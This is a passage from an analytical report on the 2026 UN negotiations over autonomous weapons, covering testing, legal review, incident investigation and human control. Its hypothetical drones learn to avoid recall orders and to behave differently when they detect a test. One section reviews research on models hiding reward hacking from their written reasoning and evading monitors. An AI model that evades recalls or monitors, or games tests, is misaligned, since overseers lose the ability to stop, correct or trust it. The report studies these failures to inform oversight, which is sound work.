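The ICRC offered the most promising compromise, suggesting simulations that are "to the extent feasible" representative of the expected operational environment and able to assess the weapon's performance there. Singapore, India, Belgium and Panama supported this. "Representative" is a better word than "realistic" because it refers to whether the simulation covers the conditions the weapon is expected to face. A lifelike simulation could still omit some of them, such as snow.

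Even so, the table of detected tests gives both words some practical value, because a simulation that closely resembles the front line gives the software fewer cues that it is in a test. No delegation made this argument on 2 September, when the case for realism was based on unfamiliar conditions.

Stop Killer Robots had gone further in March, when it said that realistic simulations can indicate how a weapon will behave only if the weapon is simpler and deterministic. Its doubts about complex weapons are justified, but "deterministic" is probably the wrong dividing line. A trained network can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and still behave unexpectedly on an input nobody tried. A shell's fuse is not deterministic, because it fails at random, yet it is easy to test. How well tests predict a weapon's behaviour depends on whether they include the situations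 it will meet, and whether it responds to them as it would in real use.

It is unclear which version of the testing provision states adopted on 4 September, because the chair's outline of the elements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* did not mention testing by name.

### Legal review

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish the result.

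Lawyers who review a weapon depend on its testers' findings. They would receive a clean test record for the drone that recognises tests, and would probably approve it. They are more likely to catch the problem with the drone that avoids recalls, because they do not have to accept the engineers' definition of its function. A reviewer who asks how a commander would stop an attack when civilians appear in effect makes recall a required function, which someone then has to test.

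In August the chair aligned the paragraph on legal reviews with Article 36. The United States objected to "must" and "across the life cycle", and wanted the text to say that reviews concern "new" weapons. It suggested using the group's 2019 guiding principle on legal review. Sweden, which also wanted "new", pointed out that this principle contains "must" as well. Türkiye, which is not a party to the protocol, did not want the protocol's language in a text for all states, and China and Israel also preferred a weaker verb than "must". Norway could not accept "should" because it regards legal reviews as an obligation.

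Membership of the protocol may matter less than this argument implies. Ukraine observed that some states outside it have effective review procedures while some parties have none. The paragraph on reviews seems to have survived in a form that accommodates all states. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye listed it among the passages that used "must" and said that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. The paragraph would therefore not create a review obligation for a state that has none.

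The text probably also doesn't say what happens to a weapon that fails its review. Earlier drafts said that states shall refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Norway and Austria saw this as a natural complement to legal review, while Russia thought it contradicted the review, which should already have stopped such a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall" and a softer verb might have weakened existing duties.

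States will seldom be able to check one another's legal reviews. The United Kingdom particularly valued the provision's second sentence, which encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily and so build confidence in one another's standards. But the United Arab Emirates wanted any exchange to protect national security and commercial secrets, and Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. An outside reviewer may most want to see the training data if the weapon uses machine learning.

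### Whether retraining requires a new review

A separate sub-paragraph dealt with weapons that change after approval. Russia wanted to delete it because it thought legal review already covered modifications. Switzerland replied that the sub-paragraph on new weapons did not explicitly cover them, and Pakistan said that reviewing changes mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon.

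Most of the argument was about how large an impact a change must have to require a review. In December, the threshold was a "significant" impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to remove "significant" because it thought the word would allow permissive readings. By August the word was "substantial". The United Arab Emirates supported it so that minor changes would not automatically lead to a review, but New Zealand pointed out that a state may need a review to find out whether a change has a substantial impact. New Zealand and the United Kingdom suggested "material" as a possible replacement, and the United Kingdom said reviewers were more familiar with that standard. The chair used "material" throughout his revised draft of 3 September.

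The United States proposed a different test, under which a state should review a modification that could make every use of the weapon unlawful, or could substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. Brazil thought this might avoid the long debate about what counts as substantial. The test has the advantage of being based on the legal result rather than the size of the technical change, but someone still has to predict that result before deciding whether to review the modification.

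Retraining shows why this is difficult. Suppose the developers add snow to the simulation and retrain the drone so that it stops mistaking tankers for radar vehicles. The retraining is meant to change how the drone identifies targets, so it would probably require a review under any of these thresholds.

Now suppose the developers retrain the drone only to save fuel, and nobody intends or expects its targeting to change. The shorter routes run through valleys, and the drone misses more recalls. This is a material change in the weapon's effects, but the developers would see no reason to ask for a review, because they would discover the change only by testing for it. New Zealand's objection is strongest in this kind of case. With hand-written software, an engineer can usually point to the lines she changed and say what they affect. Retraining can change thousands or millions of numbers at once,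 with no labels to show what each one does.

An upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, based on 3,000 trials without a failure, also applies only to the version that flew those trials. The new version may be very similar, but testing has to establish how similar.

One practical solution would be for an army to rerun a fixed set of tests, including tests of recall, after every retraining, and send the weapon back for legal review only if the results changed by more than a set amount. That would meet the Emirates' concern about trivial changes and most of New Zealand's concern about circularity. It would still miss a drone that recognises the tests and behaves differently during them, and it would not suit weapons that keep learning during a mission. The drafts dealt with those weapons separately.

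### Anthropic's dispute with the US government

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US government publicly disputed who decides whether a machine-learning system is reliable enough to use in a weapon. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes the dispute from the viewpoint of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Department of War pressed the company to change these terms.

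Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers did not yet exist. The department held that it should be free to use the model for all lawful purposes. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Varella calls retaliation. As of March, the US military was still using Claude in its war on Iran and reportedly planned to phase it out.

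Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. According to the reported wording, its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore does not apply to a weapon if no law, regulation or policy requires human control of it, and the department can change its own policy.

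Amodei's statement, as quoted, gives no function, conditions or failure rate, so nobody could check it as an engineering claim. It still deserves some weight, because a manufacturer knows its own test results and seldom tells a large customer that a product is unfit for a purpose. The government's position was about who makes the decision, so it did not have to refute him. The law of war mostly supports the government on that point. Article 36 places the duty of review on states, though the United States is not a party to the treaty, and no rule obliges an army to accept its supplier's judgement.

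The commander who relied on the manual and trusted the recall to work had a reasonable excuse, and so perhaps did the officials who approved the drone because its tests had shown no problems. But after a manufacturer has told them in writing that its system is not reliable enough to select targets alone, they would need strong evidence of their own to claim they had anticipated its effects.

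## Traceability, explainability and the investigation of incidents

Test records and manufacturers' warnings concern what people could have known before an attack. After an attack goes wrong, traceability helps investigators establish what the weapon did, and explainability helps them establish why.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from records, the data and software version behind a weapon, the orders it received and the outputs it produced. Explainability is the ability to say why the weapon produced an output, in terms that a decision-maker can use. On 2 September 2026 the United Kingdom called for autonomous weapons to be explainable "to those making decisions over the development and use of the system", according to the United Nations transcript. The United Kingdom thus specified an audience, but a commander deciding whether to fly a drone needs a different explanation from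 an engineer who must repair it.

A weapon can be traceable or explainable without being both. Anyone can explain how a pressure mine works, but the mine keeps no record. A drone might store every image and steering command from its flight, yet engineers might still be unable to say why it turned left. Neither property identifies the person accountable for the harm.

In symbols, a trained drone chooses its action at time t like this:

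a_t = π_θ(o_1, …, o_t)

Here o_1 to o_t are everything the drone's sensors and radio have delivered, a_t is the action, π is the policy, and θ stands for the numbers set by training. If the army has kept the observations, the actions and θ, investigators can rerun the policy and check that it produces the same actions. They can also change an observation and see whether the action changes, so good records let them explain behaviour by experiment. But the formula has no term for the drone's objective. Any objective it has learned is spread across θ, so investigators will not find it stated in a log entry.

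### What a record of the patrol drone would contain

To investigate the patrol drone properly, an army would need to keep:

- the version of the trained policy, with the reward, simulated landscapes and test results that belong to it
- the area, time limit and target type that the operator entered, and any later changes
- what the drone received, including images, position, sensor checks, radio signal strength and recall orders
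- what it did, including the objects it detected, how it scored them, its routes and its shots
- what the operator's screen showed, and when

Keeping the software's exact inputs takes a lot of storage. Uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second comes to about 1.3 terabytes over a two-hour patrol. Compression saves space but alters the pixels slightly, so the software might score a vehicle differently in a rerun. The drone also cannot transmit from behind a ridge, so it has to store the record on board, and the army loses that record if the enemy shoots the drone down. As a compromise, the army could keep exact inputs only for the minutes around each shot and each loss of radio contact. If it kept them only around shots, it would lose most of the evidence about recalls.

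### The inquiry into the tanker

In the tanker case, these records would rule out most explanations quickly. The operator's entries match her orders, the sensor checks show no fault, and the software version is the one reviewers approved. The stored image shows a snow-covered tanker that the software scored as a radar vehicle, and the training record includes no images of snow. That is enough evidence for a commander to stop flying the drone in snow.

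It does not show whether the drone misidentified the vehicle or had learned to strike long vehicles on high ground. Investigators could rerun the policy on four versions of the scene, with the tanker on a hill and in a valley, each with and without snow. If the drone attacks a tanker on a hill even without snow, grounding it in winter will not be enough. However, edited images are also unfamiliar to the software and might produce odd results for that reason alone.

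### The inquiry into the missed recall

In the recall case, the records lead investigators towards the wrong conclusion. Suppose the operator sends the recall at 14:06. The drone has been behind a ridge since 14:02, and it strikes the radar vehicle among the refugees at 14:11. The radio worked before and afterwards. An inquiry could reasonably find that the terrain blocked the signal and close the case. The finding would be true, but it would not explain why the drone was behind the ridge. High ground also hides a drone from enemy radar, which most pilots would consider a good reason to fly there.

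Records of other missions would help investigators more than a closer look at this one. Suppose a drone with ordinary routes misses 20 per cent of recalls in this terrain, while one that has learned to avoid recalls misses 70 per cent. Suppose also that investigators initially give learned avoidance a probability of 2 per cent. If the recalls are independent, each missed recall multiplies the odds of learned avoidance by 3.5 (0.7/0.2), and each recall that gets through multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3/0.8).

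| Recalls on record | Missed | Probability of learned avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 per cent |
| 5 | 4 | 53 per cent |
| 10 | 8 | 98 per cent |

The fatal mission alone gives little reason for suspicion. Ten missions would be almost enough to decide between these two explanations, but most of the failed recalls in those missions would probably have hurt nobody.

The table leaves out a third possibility, that the drone hides from radar and misses recalls as a side effect. Such a drone could miss as many recalls as one that avoids them. To tell the two apart, developers could repeat the missions in simulation with the army's radio mast moved to the other side of the ridge and the enemy radar left in place. A drone that hides from radar should keep to its route, and one that avoids recalls should change it. The result might still be unclear if the mast and the radar were usually on the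 same side in training, because the drone may have learned only to fly low behind high ground. Its makers would then have to decide how to classify that behaviour.

Investigating an incident is also harder if the drone can recognise tests. It cannot tell an exact rerun from the original flight, because the inputs are identical, but it might notice that a simulated ridge is not real. It could therefore detect the most informative experiments, which are those that change the inputs.

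### Whether software's own account is reliable

Investigators might ask the planning assistant why it used another unit's account. If it is built on a language model, it will answer, and it may also have written out its reasoning before it acted. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this reasoning is worth reading but should not be believed without a check.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is a plausible account of how people add but not of what the model had done.

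Another Anthropic team, Chen and colleagues, put hints in test questions for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. The figure for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 39 per cent. In a second experiment, which is closer to the drone's situation, the team trained models in settings where an unintended shortcut earned reward. The models took the shortcut on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned it in their reasoning on fewer than 2 per cent.

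OpenAI's results were more encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95 per cent of a set of known cheats when it could read the other model's reasoning, and about 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. But when they penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer who trains a model to produce acceptable reasoning may therefore remove the evidence an investigator would need.

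Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the tasks were. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR reported in August 2025 that when it made the hints too complicated for this, the written reasoning nearly always revealed their use. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern, since the agents needed long chains of steps and wrote openly that the attack was out of scope.

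These findings may not last. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor. An investigator who relied on rates measured in 2025 could be too confident about a newer system.

### From language models to vision and flight control

Little of this applies directly to the patrol drone, whose software turns images and radio signals into flight commands without writing any reasoning. An army could attach a language model to describe the drone's choices in words, but those descriptions would be guesses because they wouldn't come from the software that made the choices. Some recent robot-control systems write a plan before they move. For a weapon built that way, the findings would apply to the plan but not to the software that carries it out.

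Engineers have other tools for image software, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced a result, but these can mislead too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) found that some widely used methods highlighted much the same areas even after a trained network's parameters were replaced with random numbers. An investigator who saw the tanker's outline highlighted might therefore learn where the edges in the photograph were, but not why the drone fired.

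People can sometimes find part of a learned goal inside a control policy. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied software that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and by changing a single value in one of them they could draw the software towards other places. However, the network was small and they already had a good idea what the goal might be, whereas the drone's investigators would not be given a list of candidate goals.

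Investigators can use Chen and colleagues' method on drones, although the percentages it produced for language models don't carry over. Chen and colleagues could tell that a model's stated reason was incomplete because the answer changed when they changed the hint. Investigators can similarly change a ridge or a radio mast in a drone's inputs and check whether its decision changes, provided that the army has kept those inputs and the policy that processed them.

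### The draft paragraph on investigating incidents

The drafts had a separate paragraph on incidents, which used a stronger verb than the four requirements did. Under the December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS, states "must" have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents in which the use of autonomous weapons "may involve violations of IHL" (the law of war). In August 2026, the chair added a clarification that this paragraph, then numbered 47, covered a state's own use of the weapons and not incidents involving other states' weapons.

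Russia had no objection to that change but wanted to delete the whole paragraph. It told the meeting on 2 September that the paragraph was an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs, and that "must" amounted to dictating what they do at the national level. It added that the two preceding paragraphs already covered national measures. Pakistan replied that "internal" was the key word. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that the text prescribed no forum, procedure or institution, and that customary law already contains a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations.

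Pakistan had the stronger argument, because a duty that each state carries out through its own institutions, without telling anyone else the result, interferes with very little. The reply also shows how little outsiders could have checked.

The United States said the paragraph presented good practice as a legal obligation, and asked for "should". The Geneva Conventions and their protocols do require some of what the paragraph describes, because they oblige states to repress grave breaches and suppress other violations. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, covers these duties in its study of responsibility for autonomous weapons. It is less clear that the treaties require a standing mechanism for every incident that might turn out to be a violation. In practice the United States already has one, so its delegation was resisting an international duty to do something that its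 own rules require. The American report on humanitarian-law pledges, United States (2024), describes a Defense Department directive under which legal advisers help to implement the requirements to report potential violations.

Other states' amendments mostly loosened the wording. Türkiye thought "effective internal mechanisms" began to prescribe the form of institutions, but it could accept "appropriate" mechanisms. The United Arab Emirates wanted the paragraph to refer to states' existing obligations under international law so that it would not create new ones. Ukraine, by contrast, told the afternoon session that the duties to suppress and investigate violations are customary and do not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction, and Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", according to the United Nations transcript. Even without that word, the paragraph would have allowed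 outside involvement but not required it.

### What probably reached the adopted text

On 3 September the chair cut the paragraph to what he called the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript of his presentation. He said he had also amended it to reflect states' varying obligations under the law of war. That afternoon Britain complained that the paragraph now lacked an object, which suggests that he had removed the words "investigation" and "reporting".

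It is uncertain whether the shortened paragraph survived the last day. The revised draft's elements ran to paragraph 47, but on 4 September Türkiye referred to the recommendations that follow them as paragraph 46. If the number in the United Nations transcript is correct, at least two paragraphs were removed or merged with others overnight. One was probably the final paragraph on design and development, and the other could have been almost any of the rest. Some evidence suggests that the shortened paragraph survived. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory committee that the elements still included measures on responsibility and accountability, and Human Rights Watch did not mention investigation in its list of cuts. A short paragraph about internal mechanisms most likely remains, and it probably still concerns possible violations of the law of war.

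None of the known versions required states to report incidents to other states, the CCW or the UN. The reporting in the December text was part of the "internal mechanisms", so it went up a state's own chain of command or to its own authorities. The voluntary exchange of practices in the draft on legal reviews covered how states carry out reviews, not incidents.

States have already accepted more than this in the CCW's own protocols. Under Protocol V, parties must record their use of explosive munitions as far as practicable. After active hostilities end, they must pass the information to whoever controls the affected area, subject to their legitimate security interests. The amended mines protocol has similar duties for minefields. These rules exist because people who clear land need to know what is in it. States would have a stronger motive to resist a comparable rule for learned systems,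 since a report that a drone misses recall orders when it is behind a ridge would tell an enemy how to exploit that failure. They might still have agreed to disclose that a type of failure had occurred, without giving details, especially to allies who buy the same weapon, but the published drafts did not include even this.

### Near misses and misbehaviour without casualties

An incident can fall under the December wording without causing casualties. A commander who attacks without taking feasible precautions may have violated the law even if the missile lands in an empty field, and under the words "may involve", a possible violation is enough. A state that read the paragraph broadly could investigate many near misses.

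But much misbehaviour involves no possible violation. Suppose the drone misses a recall and destroys a genuine radar vehicle with nobody nearby. A law-of-war investigator would have no case because the target was lawful, even though the same failure later kills refugees. The strike on the tanker could also escape notice. If the tanker carried fuel for the enemy's army, it was probably a lawful target too, and the army might record a success although the drone had not correctly identified the target. The paragraph would not cover a recall ignored on the test range, since the army has attacked nobody. It also would not cover the planning assistant that changed another unit's flight plans, because the assistant is not an autonomous weapon.

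Such events might still be investigated by the safety offices that many armed forces have for accidents, and a unit that loses contact with an expensive drone has its own reasons to find out why. But a safety office may not hear about a drone that misses a recall and still returns on time. That depends on national rules and on whether anyone thinks a gap in radio contact is worth reporting, and the Geneva wording would not add a duty to report it.

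Civil aviation takes a broader approach. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, states investigate serious incidents in which an accident was highly probable, even if nobody was hurt. The sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The state where an incident happens notifies the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. Armed forces could not follow this notification rule in wartime, but they could investigate near misses internally, because doing so would reveal nothing to the enemy.

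A legal investigation may also stop too early. Once investigators find that the operator sent the recall promptly and the commander relied reasonably on the manual, they know whether either broke the law and need not find out why the drone was behind the ridge. Suppose refugees were present at only one of the eight missed recalls in the table. The December wording would clearly require an investigation of that one, and its record alone would raise the probability of learned avoidance from 2 to 7 per cent.

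## Prohibition, regulation and the measures of human control

The two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons or uses and regulates the rest, is meant to prevent harm, whereas an investigation can begin only after something has gone wrong. Some of the measures in its regulatory tier, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, can contain a misbehaving weapon even if nobody knows the cause.

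### What belongs in the first tier

The approach took shape in 2021 and 2022. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting all others. A year later seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other weapons with autonomous features. By September 2026 there was little argument about this structure. One of Switzerland's three tests for the chair's revised draft was whether it contained clear prohibitions and effective regulation, and the United States thought the draft did well on that test, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September.

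States could agree on the structure because it leaves open what they should prohibit. In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles based expressly on the law of war. Their prohibitions covered weapons that were already unlawful to use, such as those designed to attack civilians. Argentina, the Philippines and others submitted a draft sixth protocol that would have gone further and banned autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The ICRC, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also want bans that add to existing law.

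The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS mostly restates existing law. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, uses whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and attacks directed at civilians. A first tier of prohibitions that restates the law does not forbid anything that is now lawful. For example, an army could still lawfully fly a drone over deserted hills even if the drone did not respond to recall commands.

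Russia sees no need for new prohibitions or restrictions. It also told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harmful effects of their use, according to the United Nations transcript. A first tier that only restates existing law adds little to Russia's obligations, which may be why Russia could join the consensus.

### The ICRC's additional bans

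In 2021 the ICRC proposed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it described as those designed or used so that their effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This goes beyond the rule on anticipating and limiting effects, because it also requires an explanation and applies to a weapon's design. The difference matters for the drone that behaves differently when it detects a test, because its engineers have good test results but cannot explain how the software decides whether to return. Under the ICRC's wording they might have to ground the drone before it ever fails, whereas the narrower rule would probably allow the flight on which it first fails.

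This proposal would cover more misbehaviour than any other proposal for the first tier. It would also forbid many weapons that use machine learning, unless states interpret the word "sufficiently" generously.

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC relied on the rule about anticipating effects together with the four requirements, rather than asking for this ban as a separate paragraph. The four requirements then disappeared. Anews reported that the ICRC's renewed call for a ban in November also covered weapons that directly target people. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* illustrates the ICRC's concern by comparing such weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable trajectory.

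The working paper proposed a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but he may look much the same to a sensor as he did before. The ICRC also fears that armed groups or criminals would acquire these weapons, and that police would adopt them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

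The ICRC's other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes it.

Neither addition would have stopped the patrol drone in the recall case, because it was targeting a military radar and the refugees were bystanders. The tanker case shows why such limits do little to prevent misbehaviour directly. A restriction on targets governs what people assign to the drone, and the army had assigned only radar vehicles. If the drone had learned to strike long vehicles on high ground, nobody had assigned it that target. The restrictions would still reduce the damage, because software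 that has not been trained to find people is unlikely to be good at finding them.

### Who exercises control, and for how long

The regulatory tier begins with a general requirement, which in December read "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". In August the chair changed the order to "control and human judgment" because several delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". He added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon will comply with the law of war.

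Israel welcomed the new order because the old phrase suggested continuous supervision. The United States said that the group had never agreed on "human control" and that weapons had contained automated controls for decades. Egypt objected that judgement determines whether an attack is lawful, while control puts that determination into effect. If control came first, it argued, a system might count as compliant because of its technical mechanisms alone, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. The patrol drone shows that this concern is reasonable, since an official checking for technical controls would find a recall function, a map of its permitted area and a two-hour limit. The new order apparently survived, since both the chair and Türkiye used it when describing the final text.

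Ireland proposed a sentence that would have covered the recall case almost exactly. It would have required people, however they exercised control, to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Ireland wanted to prevent one decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely, because such a decision means less as time passes and circumstances change. In the recall case, the commander judged at take-off that the area was empty and later judged, correctly, that the attack had to stop, but she could no longer give effect to that second judgement. Ireland's wording would apply whether the cause was a broken receiver or a badly chosen reward.

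Singapore thought the phrase implied constant human control, which would contradict autonomy and be impossible in air defence. Germany liked most of the sentence but, for a similar reason, suggested cutting the words about the whole operation. Ireland had already said that the phrase meant a retained capacity for control, not constant control. Singapore's objection is convincing for a weapon that has seconds to respond, but much less so for a two-hour patrol. A qualifier such as "where feasible" might have dealt with both cases.

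Without the words Germany wanted to cut, a state could argue that it was enough for the recall function to work at take-off. The chair later told the preparatory committee that the elements specify how people exercise control and judgement. The elements may therefore include part of Ireland's idea, but probably not Ireland's full wording.

### Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks

The table compares the measures in the December text with the evidence about the adopted elements.

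| Measure | December 2025 text | Later changes | In the adopted elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included | Kept | Probably |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Chair removed it in August | Probably not |
| Defined perimeter, and military objects only | Included | Gone by the July draft | Probably not |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system | Included | "Significantly" became "substantially", then a form of "material" | Yes |
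| Timely deactivation or a self-neutralisation mechanism | Included | No major change known | Probably |

The December list also called for a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations. In the recall case, the army fully met this condition, but the drone still struck among the refugees.

Limits on time are more useful, and a rough calculation shows how much they help. Suppose refugees enter the patrol area at random, on average once every 20 hours, and the operator orders a recall as soon as they do. In a patrol of T hours, the chance that they arrive is about T/20. On average they arrive halfway through, which leaves T/2 hours. If the drone misses a share q of its recalls, the average time it spends hunting with refugees in the area is

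q × (T/20) × (T/2) = qT²/40 hours

Halving a patrol cuts this time to a quarter, because T is squared. The table uses the rates from the investigation of the recall case, in which an ordinary drone missed 20 per cent of recalls and a drone that had learned to avoid them missed 70 per cent.

| Two hours of patrolling | Ordinary drone | Drone that avoids recalls |
|---|---|---|
| One two-hour patrol | 72 seconds | 252 seconds |
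| Four half-hour patrols, with a check for civilians before each | 18 seconds | 63 seconds |

The drone that avoids recalls exposes refugees to slightly less danger on short patrols than an ordinary drone does on a long patrol. The army does not need to know that the drone is faulty to get this benefit. The same is true of the drone that recognises tests, because the calculation does not depend on why a recall fails or on how the drone behaved on the test range.

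The calculation assumes that the drone stops after half an hour. Its fuel will run out whatever the software has learned, and a drone with two missiles cannot fire a third. But if the area and time limits are only numbers that the operator enters into the learned software, the army is relying on that software to stay within them, as it relied on it to carry out recalls. A limit restrains a misbehaving weapon when something outside the learned software enforces it. The December text did not distinguish such limits from those that depend on the software itself.

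The ICRC observed that the August measures on limits and deactivation contained the word "can", according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. The measures called for users to be able to limit a weapon's operation, but did not require them to do so every time, and set no maximum area or duration.

The limit on the number of engagements caused the most disagreement. Egypt called it one of the few quantifiable and verifiable safeguards in the text, and Ireland and the ICRC wanted it restored. Stop Killer Robots thought that a system able to carry out unlimited attacks could be neither lawful nor acceptable. Türkiye replied that a fixed number makes little sense when several platforms work together, and Czechia said that a defensive system may have to stop many incoming threats within moments. Italy feared that the limit would lead to more weapons, presumably because an army allowed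 one attack per drone could send more drones. Germany and South Korea thought the general reference to the "scale of the operation" already covered the point.

These are good reasons not to set one numerical limit for all weapons, but weaker reasons not to ask a commander to set a limit for each mission, which is all the December text recommended. A limit of one strike would still have allowed the patrol drone's fatal strike, but it would have prevented a second strike before anyone knew what had happened.

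### Mission parameters and learning in use

Another measure in the December text by the GGE on LAWS is that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It comes closer than any other measure to mentioning how learned software can go wrong, but it provides less protection than it seems to.

"Parameters" has two meanings here. To the diplomats, the mission parameters are what people set for the mission, in this case the area, the two hours and the instruction to strike radar vehicles. To engineers, a network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. If m stands for the mission parameters, the earlier formula for the drone's choice of action becomes

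a_t = π_θ(o_1, …, o_t; m)

with θ again standing for the trained numbers and o_1 to o_t for the drone's inputs. The measure protects m. The drone that avoids recalls never changes m, because it stays in its area, keeps to its two hours and strikes a radar vehicle. Its fault was in θ before it took off, and θ need not change during the flight. The drone that recognises tests complies in the same way.

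The measure is better suited to a weapon that continues to learn after activation. Italy supported it because such a system could change the parameters people had entered and cause unintended engagements. But even this weapon might change θ while m stays the same. It could still be set to target "radar vehicles" but slowly begin to classify trucks with tall loads as radar vehicles too. A more sensible reading is that the target type has changed if the drone now strikes different things, though a strict reader would say that nobody has changed it.

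Slow change also makes the threshold hard to apply. New Zealand wanted "materially" in place of "substantially" so that the measure would cover smaller changes with real effects, and the chair adopted a form of that word on 3 September. If learning makes a drone 1 per cent less likely to obey a recall after each flight, no single change is material, but after 70 flights the drone obeys less than half as often as it did at first (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). An army would notice this only if it compared the drone with the version its reviewers had approved.

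In August the chair also removed the words "while active in an operational context", because he considered such self-initiated changes undesirable at any time. Germany agreed. Without those words, the provision could cover weapons that learn between missions. It would still not cover the original training, at least on an ordinary reading, because engineers start that process and approve its result, even if they do not know everything the software has learned.

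Türkiye wanted the words restored, or an alternative that would let a person authorise the later use of a modified system instead of each modification. It argued that a weapon cut off by jamming or a cyber attack must still be able to defend itself, navigate safely and finish its mission. That is a real military need, and the alternative would work for overnight learning if the person giving the authorisation knew what had changed.

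On the last day, Türkiye put on record its reading of the measure, by then paragraph 36(d). According to the United Nations transcript, it understands that a weapon may still act autonomously, for example to protect itself or to navigate, as long as it keeps to mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. This is a reasonable reading of the words, and a drone that could not choose its own route would be of little use. But on this reading the measure does not cover the recall case, where the drone misbehaves only by navigating within authorised parameters, and where flying behind a ridge also counts as self-protection.

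### Deactivation

The December text recommended that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. States could therefore choose either measure, and the choice matters a great deal when a weapon does not behave as intended.

Deactivation by command works only if the order reaches the weapon and the weapon responds. The drone that avoids recalls flies where orders seldom arrive, but its makers could truthfully say that an operator can deactivate it, because the receiver works and the software obeys any order it receives. The drone that recognises tests would shut down promptly at every demonstration, whether or not it would do so in combat. In both cases, the army would appear to have complied.

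A mechanism that needs no order, such as a timer that the learned software cannot alter, avoids this problem. A more demanding version would lock the missiles unless the drone had received a signal within, say, the last five minutes. In the recall case, the drone went behind the ridge at 14:02 and fired at 14:11, so its missiles would have locked at about 14:07. Avoiding the signal would also no longer help the drone earn reward, because it could not destroy targets with its missiles locked. But an enemy could disarm the drone by jamming its radio, and Türkiye wants a weapon to complete its mission in that situation. The drafts left each state to decide which risk it prefers.

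The United States doubted that the measures on mission parameters and deactivation are always necessary to comply with the rules on attacks. This seems right for deactivation, since nobody can deactivate an artillery shell after it is fired. The case for requiring deactivation gets stronger the longer a weapon searches for targets on its own, but no version described in the debate varied the requirement with time.

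### What the verbs mean in a text that binds nobody

A non-binding text creates no obligations, whichever verb it uses, but its verbs show what states were willing to describe as existing law.

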